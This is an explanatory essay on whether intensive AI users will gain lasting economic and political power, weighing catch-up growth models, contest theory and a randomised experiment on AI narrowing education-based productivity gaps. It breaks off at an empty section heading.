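# Will heavy users of AI gain lasting economic and political power?

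## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Some people and organisations use artificial intelligence far more than others. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started using systems that write text and computer code on request. Most use them lightly, but a much smaller number delegate a large part of their daily work to them. Some writers expect this gap to widen until the heaviest users hold decisive economic and political power. Others expect imitation, competition, falling prices and law to keep the gap small or close it.

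By 2026 the heaviest users were lightly supervising agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026) described telling an AI what software he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to the finished product. Axios reported in *The three realities of AI* that Andrej Karpathy, formerly an AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, spends 16 hours a day issuing commands to swarms of agents. Most people use AI very differently. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, nearly half of US adults use chatbots, but mostly to look up basic information, and millions more encounter AI only in search summaries and customer-service bots they didn't choose to use.

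### The strong claim, the weak claim and the opposing view

Heavy users are the people and organisations that rank near the top in AI use, whether measured by time, tasks delegated or computation consumed. The strong claim is that they will gain decisive and lasting economic and political power. Power is decisive if its holders can settle outcomes over other people's objections, and lasting if they keep it after the tools that produced it have become ordinary.

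In Silicon Valley, people who make this claim warn of a "permanent underclass" of those who adopt AI too slowly. *Escape the Permanent Underclass* explains the mechanism through subscription prices. Someone who doesn't use up a $20-a-month account may not learn enough to justify paying $200, and someone who isn't juggling several $200 accounts may not be productive enough to afford a research agent at $20,000 a month, a price it predicts OpenAI will charge. Competitors who can pay would then pull further ahead at every stage. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* instead uses the phrase to mean mass unemployment, which could happen even if everyone used AI equally.

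Other versions concern larger actors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the strong claim to firms and states, arguing that their AI advantages compound over time and systematically eliminate competition. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, applies it to countries. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he warned that a few will pull ahead while others fall behind in ways that "will be difficult to reverse". The remedy is heavier use of AI, which his employer sells, and Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that this would primarily benefit OpenAI.

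Few of these writers argue all the way from a person's own use of AI to control over a government. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley comes close to the strong claim in *The AI haves and have-nots*. He argues that the gains compound, because practised users reinvest the time they save in learning the next tool, and that a small group will accrue "disproportionate practical power", by which he means knowledge, time, options and resilience. But he explicitly rejects the picture of a priesthood of AI sorcerers above a mass of peasants.

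The weak claim is that intensive users earn more for a while. Shumer holds it, despite the alarm in the rest of his essay. He tells readers that being early is the biggest advantage they can have, and that whoever can do a three-day analysis in an hour will be the most valuable person in the room, but he adds that "once everyone figures it out, the advantage disappears." Axios' *America's next class war* uses stronger language, of a skills gap hardening into a class gap, but it also tells readers that they can escape it by experimenting, which makes the gap much less permanent than the headline suggests.

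The opposing view is that diffusion and regulation limit the gap. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, and of the skill to use it, from early users to everyone else. Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?*, argues that the tools change so quickly that early adopters lose their advantage as fast as they gain it. She thinks that whether an underclass forms will depend on politics, and hardly at all on whether people began tinkering in 2025 or 2026. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer, grant that a handful of laboratories drive the technology. But they think it could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time" because the product works in plain language, costs little and requires no degree.

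These opponents disagree about law. Piper looks to politics to decide the outcome, while Chilson and Frazier want "right to compute" statutes that would restrain governments from limiting people's use of AI. They need not agree about speed either. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, and in *AI as Normal Technology* he advises policymakers to promote diffusion. According to the publisher O'Reilly, he sees the bottleneck as the slow work of changing workflows and learning new skills. Slow diffusion gives laggards time to adapt before much is at stake, but it also gives anyone who has already reorganised their work a longer lead.

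*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, calls the two outcomes "catch-up" and "lock-in". In catch-up, prices fall, tools improve, employers train their staff, and the people with the most to gain begin to use AI well. In lock-in, early adopters extend their lead through network effects, accumulated skill and better workflows.

### Five steps

The strong claim is a chain of five statements:

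1. Use differs greatly between people or organisations.
2. Heavier use causes higher output.
3. The user keeps the gain.
4. The lead lasts.
5. The gain buys political power.

The strong claim fails if any of the five steps is false. Suppose a freelance designer doubles her output with AI, but the going rate for a design halves. Her income stays the same, so the third step is false. If she instead keeps the extra income for two years, until her rivals learn the same methods, she has had only a temporary windfall. The weak claim needs only the first three steps, so it can be true while the strong claim is false.

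The claim is less likely to be true than any one of its five steps, because all of them must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). At 60 per cent per step, the figure is about 8 per cent.

The fourth step can hold even if the laggards keep growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a toy example in which two groups follow the same growth curve, E(t) = e^(t^n), but one is s years ahead. The ratio of the leading economy to the other is then e^((t+s)^n − t^n). If n = 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at e^s. If n is greater than 1, the growth rate itself increases and the ratio rises without limit, even though the second group stays only s years behind. The example assumes that the laggards cannot shorten the delay by copying, which the opposing side disputes.

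A standard argument for the fifth step is that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, and that the influence then protects its position in the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Luigi Zingales for this argument. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts it must also explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. The most obvious of these mechanisms are elections, courts and competition law.

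Heavy users of AI could also gain political power directly, without first getting richer. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes how well-resourced actors could use swarms of AI agents to overwhelm public consultations or run influence campaigns, and how grassroots groups could use agents to draft policy proposals. The same five steps apply here, with letters, advertisements and legal drafts as the output. For example, a lobby that sends ten times as many submissions gains nothing if its opponents do the same or if officials stop reading them.

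### Two kinds of power and three possible winners

Economic power means income, wealth and market share. Political power means influence over what governments do, together with control of force. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power more finely, into five kinds: economic power, power over what counts as fact, power over how people interpret facts, authority through institutions and law, and physical power through armies, police and critical infrastructure. Political power as defined here combines authority over government with physical force. Someone whose AI-assisted newsletter reaches a million readers has power over how people interpret facts, which becomes political power once it changes what officials do.

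*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes *de jure* political power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which groups with greater economic might typically possess. The fifth step is a claim about *de facto* power. The extreme case is a small elite with *de facto* control over political and economic decisions worldwide, which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. Hadshar warned that this could happen gradually, as inequality rises and the public becomes less able to understand events, as well as through a coup.

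Who would make up such an elite is a separate question. Suppose a translator uses AI to finish in a day what used to take her a week. If her clients keep paying the old rates, she gains. If other translators do the same and rates fall, her clients gain. If the AI company raises its price enough to take most of her extra income, the gain goes to its owners and to the owners of the chips and data centres it uses. The same increase in output can therefore benefit any of three groups: intensive users, owners of AI companies and computing hardware, and the public as consumers.

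The permanent-underclass argument predicts that heavy users will gain the most, Chilson and Frazier expect the public to benefit, and several writers expect the gains to go to owners. Andrew Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, thinks AI may narrow wage gaps between workers while a handful of model providers charge the whole economy for access. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that even if many people can draw on the same knowledge, its benefits flow to those with the capital to act on it. The most radical version is in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most human mental work). It argues that once machines do nearly all paid tasks better and more cheaply, human labour loses its market value.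 On this argument, skilled users lose out along with everybody else unless they also own capital, because directing an AI is labour too.

Public discussion often doesn't distinguish between users and owners of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a single risk category for groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful AI, so an expert who fears OpenAI's shareholders and one who fears very productive freelancers would give the same answer. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists the premises behind the fear of an underclass, which are similarly ambiguous. They include both that American AI developers reap most of the gains and that power accumulates for those who deploy the best AI most effectively.

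The two positions are not equally secure. Axios noted in its article on the haves and have-nots that in June 2026 Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under US export controls. Customers who had built their working day around it had no say. Some organisations occupy both positions. Google, for example, builds models, owns data centres and uses AI in its own work.

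### Adoption, intensity and selection

Adoption is whether a person or organisation uses AI at all, and intensity of use is how much and how deeply they use it. Two accountants may pay for the same chatbot, but one asks it for a better word twice a week, while the other has it reconcile ledgers overnight and checks the results each morning. A survey of adoption would count them the same. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* describes a large difference in depth of use between typical users and "power users" who pay for the same plan.

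The distinction matters because one gap can shrink while the other grows. Everyone in the office may have a chatbot by next year, even as the gap between the two accountants widens. Sidley thinks this separates AI from the early internet, where the main divide was who had a connection, and people who were online did much the same things. Sharp and colleagues add that a working agent requires supporting software and some expertise as well as access to a model, and that some people decline to use agents for ethical or practical reasons.

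Intensity of use is also a poor measure of achievement. Analysts often count output tokens, the pieces of text or code that a model produces, to estimate how much work people hand over to AI. Heise criticizes OpenAI for equating heavier use of its models' reasoning with higher productivity. A user who lets an agent run all night on a badly framed problem uses a lot of computation and may get nothing useful from it.

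A selection effect is a difference that comes from who chooses to use AI, not from the use itself. People who read dozens of books a year, for example, tend to differ from people who read none, but they may have been more curious, better educated or less pressed for time before they started reading. In *The Coming Divide*, Daniel Miessler (2026) compares heavy AI users with voracious readers to show how large he expects the divide to become, and remarks that, anecdotally, "they tend to be the same people". If so, part of the advantage he observes among AI users would exist without AI. Axios reported in its article on class that Anthropic's researchers have conceded a similar possibility about their own experienced customers, which is that sophisticated people may have signed up first. Causation can also run the other way, since a profitable firm can afford more AI than a struggling one.

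### What each kind of evidence can test

Usage records are the best evidence of whether some people use AI much more than others, because an AI company can count every request. But each company sees only its own customers and seldom knows what they earn. Surveys can include people who use several products or none, but they depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit.

Randomised experiments can test whether using AI raises output. They assign the tool at random, so a selection effect cannot explain the result. But when experimenters give participants access, training and a well-defined task, they remove the inequality that the strong claim starts from. Imas and his co-author therefore treat experiments as measures of AI's potential, and data on people who made their own choices about using it as measures of how much of that potential they realise in practice. Short trials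 also cannot show whether a lead lasts.

Company accounts and career records provide evidence on whether users keep the gains from AI. This evidence is necessary because gains on single tasks do not automatically raise a firm's productivity or its staff's wages, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee. Selection bias also affects this evidence most, since well-run firms may adopt AI early and would have grown anyway. Studies that follow the same firm or worker before and after adoption reduce this bias but do not remove it.

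Evidence for the fifth step comes from elections, lobbying campaigns and government decisions, but each outcome usually has several rival explanations. Economic theory can state the conditions under which a lead compounds, but data are needed to show whether those conditions hold. Only history covers the decades needed to see whether an advantage lasted and whether its holders came to rule, as in the long debate over whether cavalry created aristocracies. Historical patterns may not apply to AI, though, because a warhorse cost a fortune and a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month.

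## Economic theory: when a lead compounds and when it is competed away

The standard model of what happens to a lead when other people can copy it comes from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, by Nelson and Phelps (1966). They wanted to explain why schooling pays, and their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted new methods earlier. An educated farmer could read the technical journals and judge which ideas were promising, while a less educated one was prudent to wait until someone he knew had tried the method and done well. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of this pattern might be a selection effect, since some farmers were both educated and progressive because they came from prosperous families.

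### How fast the laggards copy

Let T be the level of best practice, which grows at a constant rate g, and let A be the level of the laggards' practice. Laggards copy best practice at a catch-up rate c, so A grows at the rate c(T − A)/A. The further behind they are, the faster A grows, because they have more to copy. Nelson and Phelps made c depend on education.

The ratio R = T/A grows at the rate g − c(R − 1), the leaders' growth rate minus the laggards'. While R is close to 1, the laggards have little to copy, so the gap widens. As R rises, copying speeds up until both groups grow at the same rate, and R then stays at 1 + g/c.

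For AI, T can stand for the output per hour of the heaviest users and A for that of other people in the same line of work. R is then the ratio of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that best practice doubles every year, which makes g about 0.7. If c = 1, which would close 63 per cent of a stationary gap in a year, R settles at 1.7. If c = 0.1, which would close about 10 per cent, R settles at about 8. In this model, any copying limits the ratio, but slow copying leaves the laggards with about an eighth of the leaders' output per hour. Even then, the laggards' output per hour also doubles every year, about three years behind the leaders'.

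The two cases look similar at first. If everyone starts level, R after one year is 1.5 with fast copying and 1.9 with slow copying. After five years, it is 1.7 with fast copying and 7.1 with slow copying. From a study of a new tool's first year, it would be hard to tell whether the gap had almost stopped growing or would become much larger.

A large gap requires fast progress as well as slow copying. If best practice improved by only 2 per cent a year, even c = 0.1 would leave a ratio of just 1.2, and if progress stopped, the gap would close completely. This can be consistent with Piper's argument that rapid change wipes out early adopters' advantage, because g includes only progress that people have to learn. A new model that doubles the productivity of both novices and experts leaves the ratio between them unchanged, and one that makes the experts' old tricks unnecessary lowers it. Piper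 is in effect claiming that most AI progress is of these kinds.

Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model, in which laggards follow after a fixed delay, as in the toy example of two economies s years apart. They found it unsatisfactory because people copy sooner when copying is more profitable.

### When the gap has no limit

The limit on the gap depends on the assumption that distance makes copying faster. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) considered that distance may also make copying harder, because a frontier method may not suit someone who lacks the equipment or training it was designed for. In their alternative, laggards who invent nothing themselves grow at c(1 − A/T), which never exceeds c however much there is to copy. If c is greater than g, the ratio settles at c/(c − g). With g = 0.7 and c = 1, that is 3.3, about twice the earlier figure.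 If c is smaller than g, the ratio keeps growing. With c = 0.1, it would eventually double about every 14 months.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions against productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The version in which distance hinders copying fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 had fallen further behind by 1995. The threshold had risen slightly by then, but only four countries were still below it. Countries with very little schooling are a poor guide to office workers using chatbots, but they show that a gap can grow without limit and that laggards can stop it growing by acquiring what they lack.

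A lead can also help the leaders extend it. Sidley argues that practised users reinvest the time they save, which would make g rise with the gap. Suppose the leaders grow at g + k(R − 1), where k measures how much a lead speeds up their further progress. If c is greater than k, the ratio in the original model then settles at 1 + g/(c − k), which is higher than it would be without reinvestment. With g = 0.7, c = 1 and k = 0.5, it settles at 2.4 instead of 1.7. If k is equal to or greater than c, meaning that a wider gap speeds up the leaders at least as much as it speeds up copying, the gap grows without limit.

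Copying of AI methods could be slow because AI yields little without complements (skill, data, capital, customers and reorganised work), which are harder to copy than a prompt. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of businesses' use of ChatGPT, suggests that AI could widen differences between firms, even when the models are available to all, if larger firms and those rich in intangible assets adopt it earlier and integrate it better. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) adds that technologies come in linked sequences, and treats remote work as a step towards generative AI. A firm that missed one step may find the next harder, so c could fall over time for the firms that most need to catch up.

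Data can have the same effect. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), firms with a lot of data keep improving their models while laggards start from scratch. This would raise k for the leaders and lower c for everyone else. Secrecy, high prices and legal restrictions on access would also push c towards zero, while staff who take their methods to new jobs push it up.

How fast others catch up probably also depends on the kind of work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, separate prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgment, which decides how much each outcome matters. When stronger workers are better because they predict better, AI helps weaker workers catch up by supplying the predictions. When they are better because they have better judgment, AI helps the stronger workers more, because they can tell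 which of its suggestions are worth pursuing.

### The part of the job that AI doesn't do

Someone far ahead on the tasks that AI performs may be only a little ahead on the whole job. If AI does a share p of a job s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a ten-hour job ten times faster, that half takes half an hour and the other half still takes five hours, so the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times faster.

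| Share of the job done by AI | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 100 times faster | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does half of a job, making it far better at that half hardly helps the user. Handing over more of the job helps a great deal, and agents can take on more of it. A chatbot that drafts paragraphs leaves the research, layout and emails to its user, while an agent may do all of these and leave her only the instructions and the checking. She can also start a second job while the agent works on the first, so she is limited only by how much attention each job needs from her. If each job needs a tenth of the attention it used to, she can handle ten in the time one took, even if the agents are slow. But that tenth includes checking, which takes more attention if the agents make mistakes that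 are hard to spot.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". In their model, even infinite output of most tasks leaves total output finite, because no amount of one task can fully replace another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that infinite software would make Americans only about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. He adds that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive.

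Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The historical data behind both simulations are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each year, which they call "heroic". *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, chiefly because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to these weak links.

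The gap between users depends on whether they face the same bottlenecks. If a court takes six months to hear a case, a lawyer with a hundred agents waits six months too. Her advantage grows as agents take over more of the work around the hearing. But if agents take over the entire job, her clients can use the agents directly, and her skill in directing them loses its value.

### Who keeps the gain

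Suppose accountants spend $180 to prepare a tax return and charge $200 for it. One of them uses AI to cut her cost to $60. As long as most clients still rely on accountants with the old costs, the price stays near $200, and she makes $140 on each return instead of $20. Once most of her rivals have cut their costs too, anyone who still charges $200 loses clients to someone who charges $80. When she lowers her price to $80, she makes $20 on each return again, and her clients save $120.

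A heavy user's extra profit depends on how far she is ahead of her rivals, not on her absolute productivity. If her productivity in the Nelson–Phelps model settles at 1.7 times theirs, and she can sell everything she produces at the going price, she continues to earn 1.7 times as much per hour as they do. This premium lasts but doesn't compound, and it would make her comfortable without giving her power over anyone.

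In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States after the Second World War kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. The estimate covers those who introduce new technology, so it doesn't directly measure what early users keep. It is also an average, and even 2 per cent of the value of a very large innovation can make someone a billionaire.

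Most people who use AI at work are employees, and their pay depends on what another employer would offer them. An analyst who doubles her output with methods of her own can ask for a raise, because a rival firm would pay for the same methods. If the improvement comes from her firm's data and custom agents, she can't take it with her, and the firm can keep most of the gain until its competitors catch up. Wages also depend on how much of a job AI automates. Jones notes that there are more radiologists today than in 2016, and that they earn more, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that year that hospitals should stop training them. Automating three quarters of a job can raise wages by making the remaining quarter more valuable, but wages fall when AI does the whole job, as with driving a taxi.

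### Will owners gain more than users?

Some writers think the owners of AI models and computing hardware will eventually take nearly all of the gain. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Governments of resource-rich states can neglect their citizens because these governments don't depend on taxing people's work for income. Drago and Laine argue that if AI could do that work, powerful actors everywhere would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. In an earlier essay, Drago argues that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few companies will control it.

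On this view, AI would also change what money can buy. Talent is hard to buy now because good people are scarce and hard to recognise, and some don't want to be hired. But a company can run as many copies of an AI as its hardware allows. Money would then buy results directly, and the advantage would pass from those who direct AI well to those who can afford the most of it.

Leigh cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. In the model, the higher returns compound and mostly benefit households that already own a lot of capital. He also thinks that dependence on a few model providers is new, since factories used to buy their own electrical machinery and offices their own computers.

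Two economists connect ownership to politics. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI would have done limited damage in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, but that it is arriving when a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario he considers a tail risk, in which AI companies could punish a whole country by denying it access, much as a national strike would. He says this depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models.

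The catch-up model applies to the owners of AI as well as its users. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar equation for rival AI developers, in which a follower closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Gan chose that figure to fit a scenario rather than measuring it. At that rate, if the leader stopped improving, half the gap would close in about six and a half months, and a leader could charge high prices only while it stayed ahead. Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the parameters, restrain prices further. But competition between developers does not stop the owners of chips and data centres from profiting, because every developer needs both.

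Jones also replies that income goes to whatever is scarce. Computers are everywhere, yet information technology has accounted for only a few per cent of American value added since 1985, because its price fell as fast as its use spread. If AI becomes abundant in the same way, the high returns will go to the remaining weak links, many of which are tasks that people do. Discussing the simulations at Markus' Academy (2026), an online economics seminar, Jones and Tonetti said that labour's share of income falls to zero under full automation, whereas capital's share falls under incomplete automation.

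The two sides agree more than it seems, because Drago and Laine describe an economy that no longer needs human work, while Jones describes the transition to it, which he expects to be long. Neither account gives heavy users a permanent advantage. They do best during the transition, when AI does most of a job but still needs someone skilled to direct it, and they keep that position only if the skill is hard to copy. Drago and Laine reject the view that the outcome they fear is inevitable. Jones notes that a world in which AI changes everything would have an enormous income to redistribute, though whether governments would redistribute it is a political question that his model doesn't resolve.

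### Markets in which a small edge takes most of the sales

An accountant who is 10 per cent better than another earns roughly 10 per cent more. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why earnings in some markets are far more unequal. Buyers in those markets don't accept quantity in place of quality; nobody would swap one excellent recording for three mediocre ones. The best performer can also serve everyone, because another copy of a recording costs almost nothing. Together, these conditions let someone slightly better than the rest take most of the sales.

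Software, online courses and newsletters meet both conditions, and AI may extend them to services such as advice and tutoring, which used to take up an expert's time. Sharp and colleagues describe two ways AI could strengthen dominant firms. Proprietary data could improve these firms' agents, which would attract more users and produce more data. The firms could also run more agents than smaller rivals can afford, allowing them to automate and innovate faster. Sharp and colleagues also think the opposite could happen, because cheap, capable agents would let a start-up do work that used to require a large staff.

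Rosen's argument explains why a few winners dominate a market better than it explains why they would stay dominant. If a small edge is enough to win the market, a rival who gains a small edge can take it from the winner. The winner keeps its lead only if winning helps it win again, through data, reputation or customers who find it hard to switch. Otherwise AI could produce a series of winners who become very rich but are soon replaced.

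### Contests over a fixed prize

Relative strength matters more in politics than in trade, which is important for the last of the five steps. When a baker's competitor becomes more productive, the baker may lose some sales, but he can still bake as many loaves as before, and as a customer he benefits from cheaper bread. In an election or a fight over a planning decision, only relative strength counts. Economists call such a rivalry over a fixed prize a contest.

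The usual formula goes back to Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). If one side puts in effort x and the other y, the first side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning it, is x^r/(x^r + y^r). The exponent r measures how strongly the outcome depends on effort. When r = 0, effort makes no difference and each side has a 50 per cent chance. When r is very large, the side that puts in slightly more effort is almost certain to win.

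Someone who makes twice the effort of her opponent wins 67 per cent of the prize at r = 1 and 89 per cent at r = 3. In the same formula, the catch-up model's lead of 1.7 gives 63 per cent at r = 1 and 83 per cent at r = 3, and its lead of 8 gives 89 per cent and 99.8 per cent. A productivity gap that would give one accountant a better income than another could thus let one lobby defeat another nearly every time. If both sides increase their effort equally, as in the earlier example of rival lobbies, the shares don't change, but a side that held back would lose share.

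Repeated contests can make a lead compound. Gan cites earlier work by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, who showed that rivals may choose conflict even when neither has misjudged the other, because winning now also gives them an advantage later. Suppose each side enters the next round with only what it won in the last. A lead of 2 to 1 stays the same if r = 1. If r = 3, it grows to 8 to 1 after one round and 512 to 1 after two. If r = 0.5, it shrinks to 1.4 to 1 and then to 1.2 to 1. In this simple case, the lead compounds only if r is greater than 1.

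These figures overstate what AI alone can do, because x includes everything that helps a side win, such as a campaign's money, volunteers, candidate and record in office. If AI-assisted work makes up a tenth of a campaign's total effort, doubling that work raises x by only 10 per cent. The campaign's chance of winning an otherwise even contest then rises to 52 per cent at r = 1 and 57 per cent at r = 3. Rules can also lower r, for example by limiting each organisation to one submission. Productivity gaps may therefore matter more in politics than in trade, but only where AI supplies a large part of the effort and the rules reward relative effort.

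### How unequal access to agents enters the formulas

Sharp and colleagues divide inequality in AI agents into three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. A suitable agent must exist, be legal and have the infrastructure to run on, and the person must be able to afford and operate it. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. An aggressive disposition may help in a negotiation but do harm in customer service. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run.

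An AI agent's intelligence and access to tools will probably matter most for inequality, because they determine whether it can do difficult work and whether it can act on the world or only give advice. The gap in intelligence can narrow while the gap in access stays wide. For example, cheaper computing may give everyone a clever agent, while banks and software platforms still decide whose agents may connect to their systems.

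Agents differ most clearly from earlier tools in that a user can run many at once, which resembles directing a workforce. But doubling the number of agents doesn't necessarily double what they accomplish. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which more agents improved performance on complex tasks, and others in which similar agents duplicated each other's work and returns diminished steeply. If effective effort grew with the square root of the number of agents, a lobby would need four times as many agents as its opponent to make twice the effort. Several weaker agents can also outperform a single better one if they differ enough from each other, which gives poorer users some room to compensate for lower quality.

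When AI agents negotiate or bid against each other, the party with the better agent can gain directly at the other's expense, even in ordinary commerce. A shopper whose agent haggles badly pays more to a seller whose agent haggles well. Parts of trade would then resemble contests, and the gap between users would matter more there than in the accountants' market.

### What the data would have to supply

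The models' answers depend on six quantities.

| Quantity | What to measure | What would support the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| g, growth of best practice | How fast the heaviest users improve, beyond what new models give everyone | Fast growth that continues for years |
| c, catch-up rate | How quickly lighter users close the gap, and whether distance slows them down | Slow copying, especially by those furthest behind |
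| k, reinvestment | How much a lead speeds up the leader's further progress | k close to c or above it |
| p, share of the job done by AI | How much human time the whole job still takes, including checking | A high share for heavy users and a low one for others |
| Share of the gain kept | Users' income after prices, wages and AI fees have adjusted | A large share that survives rivals' adoption |
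| r, sensitivity of a contest to effort | How far relative effort decides political outcomes, and how much of it AI supplies | r above 1, with AI supplying much of the effort |

Sharp and colleagues note that much of this has not been measured for agents. They propose tracking how many agents people deploy by income and region, comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks, and having agents of different tiers negotiate with each other under controlled conditions. To estimate c, researchers would also need to follow the same light users long enough to see whether they catch up.

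## Controlled experiments: who gains most when everyone has access

Experiments test the second step, that heavier use causes higher output, and also show who gains most from AI. Weaker performers usually gain more than stronger ones when researchers give everyone the same AI and the same task, but stronger performers have sometimes gained more when people have to decide what to do with the AI.

### One task, two levels of education

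Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran an online experiment with 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. Of these, 654 had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary degree. The other 520 had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of such a degree or had never started one. Most earlier studies had instead compared stronger and weaker workers within one occupation, where employers tend to hire people with similar schooling.

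Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliances shop. They had to read a report with text, a chart and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. After a short tutorial, 562 randomly chosen participants could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. The rest worked alone. Content made up two thirds of the score and writing one third. An AI model graded every answer ten times. Two economics students regraded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had access to the assistant, and gave similar scores.

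| | Less educated | Better educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Minutes taken without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Follow-up score after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up score after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's results spread, and zero is the average for the less educated group without AI. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.55 would mean that the average better-educated participant scored higher than about 71 per cent of the less educated.

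Access to AI closed three quarters of that gap, and the remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than better-educated people without it. Only 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the better educated reached the top of the scale with AI, so the groups didn't converge merely because everyone got full marks. The exception to this levelling was time, where the better educated saved slightly more, although this difference could also be due to chance.

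In the chat logs, both groups relied on the assistant about equally. They sent an average of almost three messages each and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's components. About two thirds of users told the assistant to draft the reply. But the better educated gave it more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to start with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the conversation in an organised way. The less educated were 10 points more likely to paste in the assistant's text unchanged, while the better educated more often combined it with their own writing.

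These habits and the other measures of how people used the assistant account for about half of the variation in users' scores. Better prompting didn't necessarily cause the better scores, because someone who writes a precise request may also be good at business problems. But the result shows why counting messages or output tokens could miss the difference between skilled and unskilled use.

Right after the task, everyone answered questions about the same case without AI. They explained the root cause as if their boss had asked in person, then answered two multiple-choice questions. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, and the better educated did about as well either way. Using AI therefore didn't harm people's understanding of the case on average, but a gap between the two education groups remained when they worked without it.

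How much people retained depended on how they had worked. Cruces and colleagues grouped participants with access to AI by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Those who requested a lot of help wrote equally good replies whether they worked quickly or slowly. But on the follow-up questions, the slow workers in this group scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than people who had requested little help and worked quickly, while the fast workers scored 0.07 higher than that same baseline. Participants chose their own pace, so part of this difference may be a selection effect. The questions also came minutes later and concerned the same case, so they can't show whether anyone acquired a lasting skill.

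### Earlier evidence of levelling

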